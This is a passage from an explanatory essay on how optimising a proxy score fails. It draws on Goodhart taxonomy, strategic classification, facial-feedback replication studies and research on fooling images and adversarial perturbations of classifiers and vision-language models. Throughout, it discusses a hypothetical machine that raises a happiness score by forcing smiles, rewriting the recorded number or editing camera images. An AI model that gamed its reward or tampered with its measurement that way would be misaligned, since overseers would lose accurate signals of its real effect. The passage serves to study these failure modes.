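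Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three subtypes by where somebody intervenes, and two of them fit this chain. Setting the smile is an intermediary intervention, since the smile lies between the goal and the measure. Changing the record is metric manipulation, which they illustrate with a teacher who alters the grades. The third subtype is an intervention on a shared cause. In their example, the same students tend to do well on two tests, partly because they are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everybody in that skill, results on one test become a poorer guide to results on the other. This subtype is the least alarming because the students may still be better off, but the teacher may go on relying on a link that the training has weakened.

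Which point the machine chooses depends on how hard each one is to reach. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) studies people who change their behaviour to get a better score. The paper calls the change an improvement if it raises the quality that the score is meant to measure, and gaming if it raises only the score. In one example, a cause X raises the quality Y, Y raises a sign Z, and the scoring rule reads only Z. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people who want a high score will raise X as well, and Y will improve even though the rule reads only Z. For example, somebody paid to smile all day might go to bed earlier because smiling is easier after a good night's sleep, and end up happier.

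So rewarding an effect does not always fail, and for people with ordinary abilities, bringing about the intended cause is often the easiest way to get the effect. That gives little reassurance about a very capable machine. Making a thousand people happy is slow and difficult even for a clever machine, while rewriting the number that records their happiness takes almost no effort once the machine has access to it. The more control the machine has over the later steps between cause and reward, the less it gains by acting on the earlier ones.

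### What a recogniser of effects can learn

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction. Its example is a program that reads handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand, which produces the image, and the program works backwards from the image to the intention. A recogniser that infers happiness from a face does the same.

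Schölkopf and colleagues argue that learning to predict causes from effects has an advantage, because the pattern of effects carries information about their causes. If faces fall into fairly distinct groups, a program can learn from unlabelled photographs something about where to draw its boundary. On the researchers' assumptions, unlabelled examples should not help a program that predicts effects from causes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that a meta-analysis of published benchmark studies supported this prediction.

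The main assumption is that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect doesn't depend on how common the cause is. The better-conditions policy in the smile example fits this assumption. It makes more people happy without changing how often happy people smile, which is still 80% of the time. The probability that a smiling person is happy rises from 80% to 90%, but anyone who knows the new share of happy people can calculate this. Forcing smiles changes the mechanism, so that happy and unhappy people both smile 100% of the time, and no adjustment of the old recogniser can recover the lost information.

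Such a recogniser can be excellent at detecting happiness and contain no information about what produces it. For example, people in one town might be happy when they have secure jobs, and people in another when they see a lot of their friends. If the same share of people is happy in both towns, and happy people look the same, then accurately labelled portraits from either town would train the same recogniser. Somebody who wanted to make people happier would need to know which town they were in, and could not learn that from the recogniser.

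Real photographs may also show a birthday cake or a beach behind the face, and a program can pick up those as well. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) considers inputs that include both causes and effects, such as a patient's risk factors and diagnostic test results. A program trained only to predict will use a cake because it appears with happy faces, whether or not cakes make anyone happy. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers may help to predict the human birth rate, though a politician can't tell from this whether more storks would raise it.

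In the digit example, the label is the writer's intention, which comes before the image. AffectNet's annotators chose a category after looking at a picture, so the picture is a cause of the label. A machine that edits the picture can therefore bring about what a recogniser trained on these labels predicts, which is that an annotator would call the face happy. The edit does not change the person's feelings, because they came before the picture.

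One remedy is to score causes instead of effects, for instance by rewarding the machine when people have secure jobs and time with friends. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) notes that pure gaming, where changing the scored features cannot affect the goal, is possible only if none of those features causes the goal, even indirectly. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds that rules based on causes can also stay accurate as people adapt to them if, among other conditions, people are willing to adapt far enough.

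But somebody has to know what the causes are. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a scoring rule that makes people improve is, in general, as hard as discovering the causal structure, because anyone with a procedure that reliably produced such rules could use it to work out which quantities cause which. No number of labelled faces can supply that knowledge, because they would look the same in the two towns.

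## When raising the score does change the underlying state

The town example assumed that a forced smile has no effect on mood, so forcing everybody to smile made nobody happier. Psychologists have tested that assumption. If it is false, a machine that makes people smile will make them somewhat happier as a side effect, and the causal diagram needs a second arrow, from the smile back to happiness.

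### Does posing a smile make people happier?

The facial feedback hypothesis is the idea that facial expressions influence feelings. In its best-known test, people who held a pen between their teeth, which pulls the mouth into a smile, found cartoons more amusing than people who held it with their lips, which prevents smiling. The researchers used a pen because participants who know they are smiling may guess the purpose of the experiment and report what they think the researchers want to hear.

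Later attempts cast doubt on this result. The article *Kinds of Replication* describes a project in which 1,894 people held pens and rated cartoons across 17 experiments. The average difference in ratings between smiling and pouting was 0.03 points. But a statistical review of 137 studies, which used many methods besides the pen, had found that expressions have a small effect on feelings, though its size varied a lot between studies.

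Supporters and critics of the hypothesis then formed the Many Smiles Collaboration and agreed in advance on a fair test. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) reports the results from 3,878 people in 19 countries, who took part online after reading that the study was about how movement affects mental arithmetic. Each person posed a happy face and a neutral face in random order, holding each for five seconds. After each pose they did a sum and rated how much happiness, satisfaction, liking and enjoyment they had felt, from 1 to 7. Some made the happy face by copying a photograph of an actor, some by moving particular muscles, and some with a pen. Half of all participants also looked at pleasant pictures while posing.

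The main analysis covered only 1,504 people. Most of the others were excluded because two coders had to agree that a participant was unaware of the hypothesis, and 46% did not meet that criterion. Among those who remained, ratings were 0.31 points higher after the happy pose than after the neutral one (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.40). That is about 5% of the scale, roughly as much as the pleasant pictures added.

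Coles and colleagues also compared the happy pose with unrelated tasks, such as tapping a leg, to check whether holding a neutral face was simply boring. How participants produced the smile mattered a good deal.

| How people made the happy face | Compared with a neutral face | Compared with an unrelated task (no pictures shown) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an actor | +0.49 | +0.48 |
| Moving muscles as instructed | +0.40 | +0.20 |
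| Holding a pen in the teeth | +0.04 | −0.15 |

With looser rules about whom to exclude, the pen's effect rose to 0.14, so it may not be zero, but it is clearly smaller than the others. Possibly people infer that they are happy from noticing themselves smile, and the pen weakens that inference because, as participants reported, pen smiles look much less genuine. If facial feedback works this way, the people with wired faces in Yudkowsky's example would probably gain little from it, because they would know why they were smiling. But researchers disagree about the mechanism, and holding the pen also makes people bite, which is not part of a normal smile.

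The experiment measured feelings just after a five-second pose, so we can't infer from it how a whole day of compulsory smiling affects station staff in Tokyo. Small effects might add up over time. Many of the researchers doubt it, on the grounds that pleasant pictures work about as well and nobody has turned them into a serious therapy.

### How much a face reveals

The effect of happiness on facial expression also varies in strength. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. The actors portrayed only three of these, happiness, fear and surprise, with moderate reliability and specificity. A recogniser needs expressions that are both reliable, meaning they usually appear when the emotion is present, and specific, meaning they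 seldom appear with other emotions.

However, actors who portray happiness need not be happy. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) criticize researchers for confusing three things: how people produce expressions, how accurately observers read feelings from them, and how observers react to a face regardless of what the person feels. They consider posed faces poor evidence about felt emotion.

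*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used natural reactions instead. People in North America, Europe and Japan watched videos from a set of 2,185 and reported their feelings. Viewers' faces, taken together, very accurately predicted the average feeling that a video produced. Individual faces varied much more, partly because people felt different things, and Japanese viewers' expressions were often subtler. Facial expressions are therefore better suited to estimating how a museum's visitors felt on average than to judging how a single visitor felt.

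So happiness strongly affects faces in the aggregate, but its effect on any particular face is less dependable. A posed smile has a real but small effect on happiness. Even on the generous assumption that forced smiles raise the share of happy people in the town from 50% to 55%, the machine would still select forced smiles over better conditions, which would have raised the share to 70%.

### Gaming and improvement

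Strategic classification is the study, within computer science, of how people adapt to a scoring rule. In the version by Miller and colleagues, each person chooses the change that gives the highest score after subtracting the effort or expense of making it. A scoring rule rewards improvement if people's real quality is higher, on average, after they respond to it than before. Otherwise it rewards gaming.

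Their running example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more in order to get hired will become better engineers if contributing builds skill. If good engineers just happen to contribute more, these applicants will have longer records but no more skill.

Even a rule that uses only an effect of the quality can reward improvement when it is easy to change the cause and the effect together, as with the person who sleeps more to smile all day. Miller and colleagues calculate how much the quality rises in a simple case. A person who changes the cause by *a* and the effect by *b* expends effort ½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), where the three constants describe how hard the changes are and C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The quality then changes by exactly −C₁₂.

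The constant C₁₂ measures how the two changes interact. If it is negative, each change makes the other easier and the quality rises. If it is zero, people change only the sign. The formula also implies that if C₁₂ is positive, so that the two changes compete, people will cut back on the cause and the quality will fall below what it would be without the reward. Museum guides who stay up late rehearsing their smiles would be an example.

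### A student who can study or cheat

In most of these situations, people have several ways to raise a score, and the evaluator can't see which they used. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models this as a person dividing a fixed budget of effort among actions. Each action raises one or more visible features, and the evaluator turns the features into a score.

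In their example, a student's grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks. Cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to the mark it affects. The teacher decides how much each mark counts. If marks keep rising at these rates, an hour of each activity adds the following to the grade:

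| Weight of the test in the grade | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 | 0 | cheat |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | study |
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 3 | copy |

A teacher who counts test and homework marks equally gets a student who only studies, even though cheating is the quickest way to raise the test mark and copying the quickest way to raise the homework mark. Matching the effect of an hour of studying on both marks would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total.

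If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, 24 minutes of each would replace the hour of studying and leave 12 minutes free to earn more marks. No weighting could then make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule that rewards higher features will produce the desired effort if a student can swap it for other effort, keep every feature at least as high and have time left over. They also prove that if no such swap exists, some weighted sum of the features will produce the desired effort, and a computer can find the weights efficiently.

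The theorem clarifies when adding signs to a recogniser helps. In the student's case it helps because studying raises both marks and each kind of cheating raises only one. Suppose a recogniser of happiness reads ten signs, and faking any one of them is five times as fast as producing it by becoming happier. Faking all ten separately then takes twice as long as becoming happier. But adding signs doesn't help if one action raises them all. A student who can break into the gradebook and add marks to both columns at a rate of 100 an hour can match an hour of studying in just over a minute, and adding more columns won't help the teacher.

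The evaluator may also make people worse off even if no one cheats. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite an argument by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks about a tool that rates the risk to children in a family. The tool counts past use of public services, including food stamps, so families may avoid help they need for fear of a high rating.

All this assumes that the student knows how the grading works and what studying achieves. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who may not fully understand the rule or the causes behind it. A student who wrongly thinks that studying won't help on the test may cheat even when studying would serve them better.

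### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

The teacher in this example already knows that studying leads to learning and that cheating doesn't. Miller and colleagues prove that some knowledge of this kind is necessary.

Suppose an employer knows that open-source work and skill are directly linked, but not which one causes the other. She could find out if she had a procedure that took data about a population and the effort each possible change requires, then either returned a scoring rule that makes people improve or reported that none exists. She would give it an invented problem in which skill is the quality to improve, and people can change their open-source work effortlessly but anything else only with prohibitive effort.

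If open-source work builds skill, some rule will improve people's skill by getting them to do the right amount of it, and the procedure must return such a rule. If skill leads to open-source work instead, changing people's record can't affect their skill, and the procedure must report failure. The result therefore shows which way the causation runs, and repeating the test for every linked pair of quantities reveals the whole causal diagram. Observational data alone generally can't settle those directions, so no procedure that has only such data can always succeed.

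The proof assumes that some change to a cause always improves its effect on average, which is true in many standard models but not all. It also assumes that the arrows in the causal diagram never form a loop. Smiles and happiness seem to influence each other, so the diagram would have to treat happiness now and happiness a minute later as separate quantities.

Miller and colleagues say they have not shown that good incentives are impossible. Experiments can reveal causes, so the employer could pay a random half of her staff to do open-source work and test everyone's skill a year later. To design a good incentive, she has to do something like this or rely on someone who has.

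### Advice that gets people accepted

The same distinction applies to the advice people receive when a program turns them down. The lender who judged applicants by their shoes could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that buying Oxfords would get the loan approved, but the purchase wouldn't make the applicant any more creditworthy.

In research on automated decisions, recourse means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. Counterfactual explanations, a common form of advice on recourse, describe the smallest change to the program's inputs that would reverse the decision. Causal recourse also accounts for how one input affects another, but it too aims only at acceptance. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, propose that the advice should aim to change the person's real condition.

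Their example is a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test only if a program predicts that they are free of Covid. In the invented data, half of the visitors are vaccinated, and 91% of these are free of infection, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Symptoms match infection 95% of the time. The program learns to admit all visitors without symptoms and no others, whether or not they are vaccinated.

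A rejected visitor can suppress the symptoms with cough drops at a cost of 0.1, or get vaccinated at a cost of 0.5. Advice aimed at acceptance recommends the cough drops, which get the visitor admitted but don't treat the infection. The program's accuracy for people who follow this advice falls from about 95% to about 5%. Advice aimed at improvement recommends the vaccine, which in this simplified model works immediately and even cures people who are already infected, unlike a real vaccine. Curing the infection usually removes the symptoms, so the program will usually admit the visitor.

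Taking cough drops may not work for long. When König and colleagues retrained the program on data that included people who had followed the hospital's advice, it gave less weight to a lack of symptoms. It then turned away unvaccinated visitors whether or not they had symptoms, including those who had followed the advice.

In a larger simulation, the program predicted programmers' skill from their degrees, their experience and their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The advice aimed at acceptance was to polish their GitHub profiles. At the strictest setting, causal recourse got everybody accepted and made nobody skilled. The improvement-focused advice was to earn a degree or gain experience. It took about a hundred times as much effort, but 98% became skilled and were accepted. Other programs trained on the same data accepted 98% of the people who had improved and only 66% of those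 who had polished their profiles. Using a different program doesn't always protect against gaming, though. In a Covid screening simulation with more variables, other programs accepted nearly all of the people who had only treated their symptoms.

These simulations gave the advice-giver correct causal knowledge, which is rarely available in practice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) notes that tailoring improvement-focused advice to an individual requires a full causal model, and that a version that needs only the causal diagram relies on less accurate averages. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which studies cases where changing the inputs can also change the outcome, acknowledges that research on strategic classification is still far from usable in real social settings.

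Advice also doesn't change the incentives. The hospital can recommend the vaccine, but cough drops remain cheaper, and a visitor who only wants to get in may ignore the recommendation, as would a machine whose goal is a high score. The hospital could make the program rely less on symptoms, but the program would then be less accurate for people who aren't trying to hide their symptoms, because those symptoms are very informative.

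### The cheapest way to a higher score

Optimising a recogniser's score helps when the easiest way to raise the score involves producing the underlying state. Studying meets this condition when the teacher weights the marks well, and so does the vaccine if cough drops are expensive or don't work. Posing a smile mostly doesn't, although the Many Smiles experiment found a small effect on happiness. The easiest way also depends on who is acting, since a machine that controls the sensors can fake signs that an employee can't.

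Scoring causes instead of effects helps, but it does not guarantee a large improvement. König and colleagues ran one simulation in which every input was a cause, so gaming was impossible. Advice aimed at acceptance still improved only 41% to 49% of the people who followed it. The program accepted anyone whose predicted chance of success was at least 50%, and the least demanding advice took people just past that point. Outside a simulation, programs also tend to rely on records of causes, such as degree certificates, which people can forge in less time than it takes to earn a degree.

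König and colleagues also prove that an optimal predictor stays accurate when people act only on causes of the outcome, provided that no unmeasured factor influences several of the quantities involved. The proof also requires people's features after the change to stay within the range of the training data. Somebody who earns an ordinary degree meets this condition, but an optimiser that can push every input to its limit may not. In that case, even a recogniser that uses only causes can give a high score to something nobody wanted.

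## Why the input a classifier scores highest is not a typical example of the class

A bored visitor who smiles for money still shows the camera a real smile. A machine that makes its own pictures may get a higher score with something that is not a face at all. This can happen even if the recogniser has learned everything it could from its training photographs, because the score does not measure how much a picture resembles the members of a class.

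### Two different probabilities

A classifier estimates p(class | input), the probability that an input belongs to a class, given what the input looks like. For the face program, this is the share of photographs with a given appearance that are labeled "happy". A different quantity, p(input | class), measures how common that appearance is among happy faces.

Someone who only has to tell zebras from horses can rely on stripes. A striped deckchair would clearly count as a zebra by that rule, even though it doesn't look like one.

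A small calculation shows how far apart the two quantities can get. Suppose a program reads a single number, x, which records how far the corners of the mouth turn up. Half of the people it sees are happy. Their values of x follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around +1, and the values of the unhappy people follow another around −1. Both curves have a variance of 1. At any x, the heights of the two curves are proportional to e^(−(x−1)²/2) and e^(−(x+1)²/2). Because the groups are equally large, the odds that a person is happy are the first height divided by the second. The logarithm of these odds is

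½(x+1)² − ½(x−1)² = 2x,

so the probability that the person is happy is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). It depends only on the ratio of the two heights, which can be enormous even where both heights are close to zero.

| x | Probability of "happy" | Height of the happy curve, compared with its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 61% |
| 1 | 88% | 100% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 61% |
| 3 | 99.75% | 14% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.03% |
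| 10 | 99.9999998% | practically zero |

The most common kind of happy face, at x = 1, scores 88%. A face at x = 5 scores 99.995%, but only about one happy person in 32,000 has a value that high.

This classifier's probabilities are exactly right for the two groups, although it can't label every face correctly because the groups overlap. If we collected enough people with x close to 5, about 99.995% of them would be happy. The problem arises because an optimiser supplies inputs that come from neither group. Every increase in x raises the score, so the search continues past 1 and 5. If the largest value the camera can record is 10, the search ends at 10.

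Even a few inputs from outside the two groups make the score misleading at the extremes. Suppose one picture in a thousand is a drawing or a smudge, and that the values of x for these pictures are spread evenly between −10 and 10. At x = 1 this makes almost no difference. At x = 5, only 57% of the pictures show a happy person, and at x = 6 only about 1.5% do, although the classifier still gives a 99.9994% probability that the person is happy. When an optimiser chooses the pictures, far more than one in a thousand will come from outside the two groups.

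An optimiser that maximised p(input | class) instead would stop at x = 1, where the happy curve is highest. With many measurements, however, even the point of highest density is not typical. If each of a photograph's 10,000 pixels varied independently around its average with a variance of 1, nearly every photograph would lie about 100 (the square root of 10,000) from the average picture. The average picture would have the highest density, but photographs close to it would almost never occur. Real pixels are not independent, but a blurred average of thousands of faces is atypical for the same reason. To get a typical smile, one has to draw an example at random from the class.

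### Extremal Goodhart

The bell curves give a simple case of extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy in extreme cases. Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates it with height and basketball skill. The two usually go together, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. His height came from a pituitary disorder, so the usual link between height and skill did not apply to him. A randomly chosen seven-footer who is worse than the best player would instead be an example of regressional Goodhart.

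Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example in which points have correlated, normally distributed proxy and goal values with an average of zero, but only points inside a large circle around the average can exist. Some points are drawn, and the one with the highest proxy value is kept. At first, drawing more points raises both values of the selected point. After enough draws, the selected point lies near the edge of the circle where the proxy is greatest, and the goal there is zero, which is no better than average. Without the circle, the goal would keep rising, though more slowly than the proxy. The correlation is the same in both cases, so the difference in the goal at the extreme comes from which points are possible.

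Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In what they call model insufficiency, the proxy is only an approximation, though a good one in the range people have observed. Suppose the true benefit of something is x − x³/100. For values of x up to 1, a straight line is accurate to within about 1%, so nobody would notice from the data that the second term was missing. At x = 10, the line predicts a benefit of 10, but the true benefit is zero. In a change in regime, the proxy is correct in the observed range, but a different relationship holds beyond it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

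The bell-curve program undergoes a change in regime, because its formula is exactly right for people's faces, but almost everything an optimiser can produce at large values of x is something other than a face. A neural network will usually have this problem and a second one, which is that its formula is only approximately right even for faces.

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it becomes more powerful.

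*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests, as one remedy, choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that it leads far from the situations in which people learned the proxy. In the table, a picture at x = 3 scores 99.75% and is still a fairly ordinary happy face. Moving from 3 to 5 adds a quarter of a percentage point to the score and makes the picture about 400 times rarer. Anyone who wants a picture of a happy person is better off with the one at 3, but an optimiser that uses only the score will always choose the one at 5.

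### Breeding images for a classifier

Real image classifiers take more than a hundred thousand numbers as input, so nobody can plot their scores as a curve, but researchers can search for high-scoring images and examine them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this with two networks in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. LeNet classifies handwritten digits and misclassified fewer than 1% of its test images. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, including starfish, baseballs and many breeds of dog. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, and its highest-scoring class was correct for about 57% of new photographs.

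The evolutionary search kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it picked one of these images, changed it at random and ran the network on the result. If the new image scored higher for any class, it replaced the stored image for that class.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in their search in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and change independently. In the indirect encoding, a small pattern-producing network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. A random change to this network affects many pixels at once, so the images tend to have symmetrical and repeating patterns.

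The researchers had hoped, with some reason, to get recognisable pictures. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had used the same kind of pattern-producing network to breed images by eye. People could recognise many of the results, and AlexNet's first guess often matched the names they had given them. When images were selected by AlexNet's score instead, most were unrecognisable.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
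|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | pattern-producing network | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | pattern-producing network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

When the search varied each pixel separately, every run against LeNet took fewer than 50 generations to find images for all ten digits that looked like television static and scored at least 99.99%. AlexNet was harder to fool. Its median confidence in these images was low, but the search still found static that scored 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000 classes. When the search used patterns instead, AlexNet's median confidence was about the same as for real photographs it classified correctly, which *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives as 86.7%.

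Nguyen and colleagues called these pictures fooling images. They also made some by a faster method, which calculates how each pixel affects the score and changes all the pixels in the direction that raises it. This method also produced scores of 99.99%.

### A few features are enough

Many of the patterned images make sense to people who know the intended class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Red stitching is a discriminative feature, meaning it distinguishes baseballs from the other classes. The search had to produce such features, but it could do so without producing a whole ball.

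The patterns often repeat a feature many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the score usually fell a little, so the extra copies had been adding to it. They infer that the network had learned small and medium-sized features but little about how these fit together in a whole object. Adding another row of stitches, like moving x further to the right in the bell-curve example, makes "baseball" more probable relative to the alternatives even though the picture looks less like any baseball.

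Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the difference between the two probabilities explains this. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class, so every image falls into one of them. The region for baseballs is vastly larger than the part of it that contains photographs of baseballs. An image can therefore be far from every such photograph and still lie inside the region, far from its boundary. This hypothesis is surely part of the answer, since the bell-curve program behaves the same way without any flaw in its learning. But AlexNet's training never tested the scores it gives to static, so some of the high scores may just be accidents of its weights.

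The search did worst on dogs and cats, which account for many of ImageNet's classes. The network may have learned these animals better because it had seen so many of them. The scores may also have been low because the probabilities for all the classes must add up to 100%. An image that looks like a Japanese spaniel to the network probably looks like a Blenheim spaniel too, so neither class can get a very high score. More training data should make the network harder to fool if the first explanation is correct, and more classes should do so if the second is. Nguyen and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

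The search for fooling images found some features that several networks use and others that fooled only the network it was working on. The researchers trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Each copy gave the other's fooling images the intended label or at least the same first guess 64% of the time, but only 6% of the images scored 99% or more on both. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, made the same first guess for about one image in five. Random guesses among the 1,000 classes would match about once in a thousand times.

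Averaging the scores of several networks may not be enough to prevent this. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of three different networks, the search still found images for 231 classes with an average score of at least 90% after 4,000 generations.

### Small changes to real photographs

A year before this experiment, other researchers had found a different way to mislead classifiers. They altered a correctly classified photograph so slightly that people could not see the difference, yet the network then mislabelled it, for example calling a lion a library. Researchers call such alterations adversarial perturbations.

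The altered photograph still looks exactly like a lion, so it shows that the boundary between two classes can pass close to a real photograph. A fooling image shows how far a class's region extends beyond real photographs.

Adversarial perturbations work because small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score. The bell-curve example doesn't explain them because it has only one input, x, and a small change in x makes only a small difference. For example, a program might read the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, multiply each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and add the results to get the log-odds that a face is happy. Shifting every number by 1% of its range, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, would raise the log-odds by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. That is enough to take the probability from 0.06% to 99.9%.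 Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the log-odds by about 0.04. Ordinary camera noise therefore does little harm, while an optimiser with access to the weights can do a lot of harm with changes of the same size.

A machine that can only edit the camera's output could therefore make a frowning visitor score as happy with changes that a guard watching the screen would not notice.

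### Teaching the network to reject fooling images

Hibbard's answer to molecular smileys was that a machine could learn to tell them from people. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same idea on fooling images by adding a class for them, retraining the network with examples, and running the search again on the new network.

Retraining LeNet on fooling images did not protect it, because each network learned to reject the images it had been given but the search found others. Retraining continued up to a fifteenth network, by which time fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data. The median confidence for the newest images rose and fell between rounds, with a low of 72.5%, and was 99.15% for the last network.

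Retraining worked much better with AlexNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary class, and the median confidence the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They think this is because patterned images are easy to tell from photographs but hard to tell from handwritten digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images into the new class, although it had never seen Picbreeder images and people could recognise what many of them showed. It seems to have learned to detect the style of the pattern-producing networks, so retraining might not have worked against a search that made images in another way.

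In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment and added a simpler search. It starts with a black image, then repeatedly picks one colour value of one pixel at random, replaces it with a random value, and keeps the change if the score rises. After 50,000 attempts, the result is a black image with scattered coloured dots. They ran the search on AlexNet and two later designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The table shows the median confidence across ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

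| Network | Separate pixels, 8,000 attempts per class | Separate pixels, 50,000 attempts per class | Dots on a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The first column uses the same settings as the 2014 experiment and gives a similar result for AlexNet. The second shows that AlexNet had seemed to resist static mostly because the search was too short. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three networks, was also the easiest to fool with separate pixels. Some attempts failed, which the medians don't show. The average confidence for dotted images was only 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, compared with 99% on ViT-B/16.

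Retraining gave little protection this time. With three times as many attempts, the dotted images reached medians of 97% to nearly 100% on the retrained networks. Retraining clearly worked only for ResNet-50, where the median for separate pixels fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. However, Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network, while Nguyen and colleagues had trained theirs in full. The result is therefore strong evidence against retraining the final layer as a repair, but weaker evidence against retraining the whole network.

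### Scores without a fixed list of classes

These classifiers must divide 100% of the probability among the classes they know, with no "none of these" option unless somebody adds one. This forced choice may contribute to the fooling images, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because researchers have also fooled newer recognisers that don't have this restriction.

The model CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image. It turns each into a long list of numbers, treats the two lists as arrows, and measures how closely they point in the same direction. A score of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 means the two are unrelated, but in practice even a very good caption scores about 0.3. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for one image that would match the titles of ten famous paintings, including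 the *Mona Lisa*. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. The best image they found scored about 0.54 for all ten titles, higher than any of the paintings.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to a gap between CLIP's arrows for real images and its arrows for captions. The two kinds point in somewhat different directions, which limits how high any real image can score. An image that looks like nothing in the training data can exceed that limit. The table of bell curves shows the same pattern: the typical happy face scored 88%, and everything with a higher score was less typical.

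The dotted images also score highly on these models. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a white image and searched for changes to about 0.3% of its colour values that would make it match a caption such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". They used OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP. The resulting images scored 0.33 on average, against 0.27 for real photographs of the same classes. In 94% of cases, the intended caption scored higher than all 999 others. Images with the same number of random dots did no better than chance, so the result depended on the search.

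DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, gave similar results. The target was the average of 50 real photographs of a class, and the dotted image came closest to the right average in 86% of cases. So a recogniser can give high scores to nearly blank pictures even without a fixed list of classes or the mismatch between images and words.

When the researchers gradually blended a dotted image into a real photograph of the target, the score often fell well below that of either image before it recovered. We would not expect this drop if the dots formed a faint picture of, say, a spaniel that people can't make out. The dots also rarely fool a second model. Images made for one version of OpenCLIP ranked first on another version only 1% of the time, and on DINOv3 only 0.6% of the time. The patterned images of 2014 fooled other models far more often, perhaps because they contained features,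 such as stitching, that every network had learned to detect.

Most of the dotted images also lose their high scores after light compression or cropping. Anyone who uses a recogniser as an objective could compress each image before scoring it, or check the score against a second model. This would catch most of the existing images, but Gupta and colleagues did not include compression in the search, so we don't know how well the search would work if it scored compressed images. In 2014, averaging three networks slowed the search but did not stop it.

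Models that answer questions about pictures are harder to compare with these recognisers, because they can reply that an image shows coloured dots. Small perturbations can still mislead them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that images altered to mislead public CLIP models also misled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack on four vision-language models that raises their confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in correct ones without changing the answers. An earlier test, *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), found that GPT-4 Vision and two other models of its time stated lower confidence as photographs became more corrupted, but were still overconfident. All three studies started with existing pictures, so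 they don't show whether a search starting from a blank image could produce one that a current model would call a spaniel.

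## Images optimised under constraints: feature visualisation and its artefacts

The searches that produced fooling images could change any pixel in any way. Feature visualisation, which researchers use to study what a network has learned, runs much the same search under restrictions and often produces pictures that people can recognise. These results support a more hopeful view of recognisers. Perhaps the score accurately reflects what things look like, and the static and the dots appeared only because the search was unrestricted.

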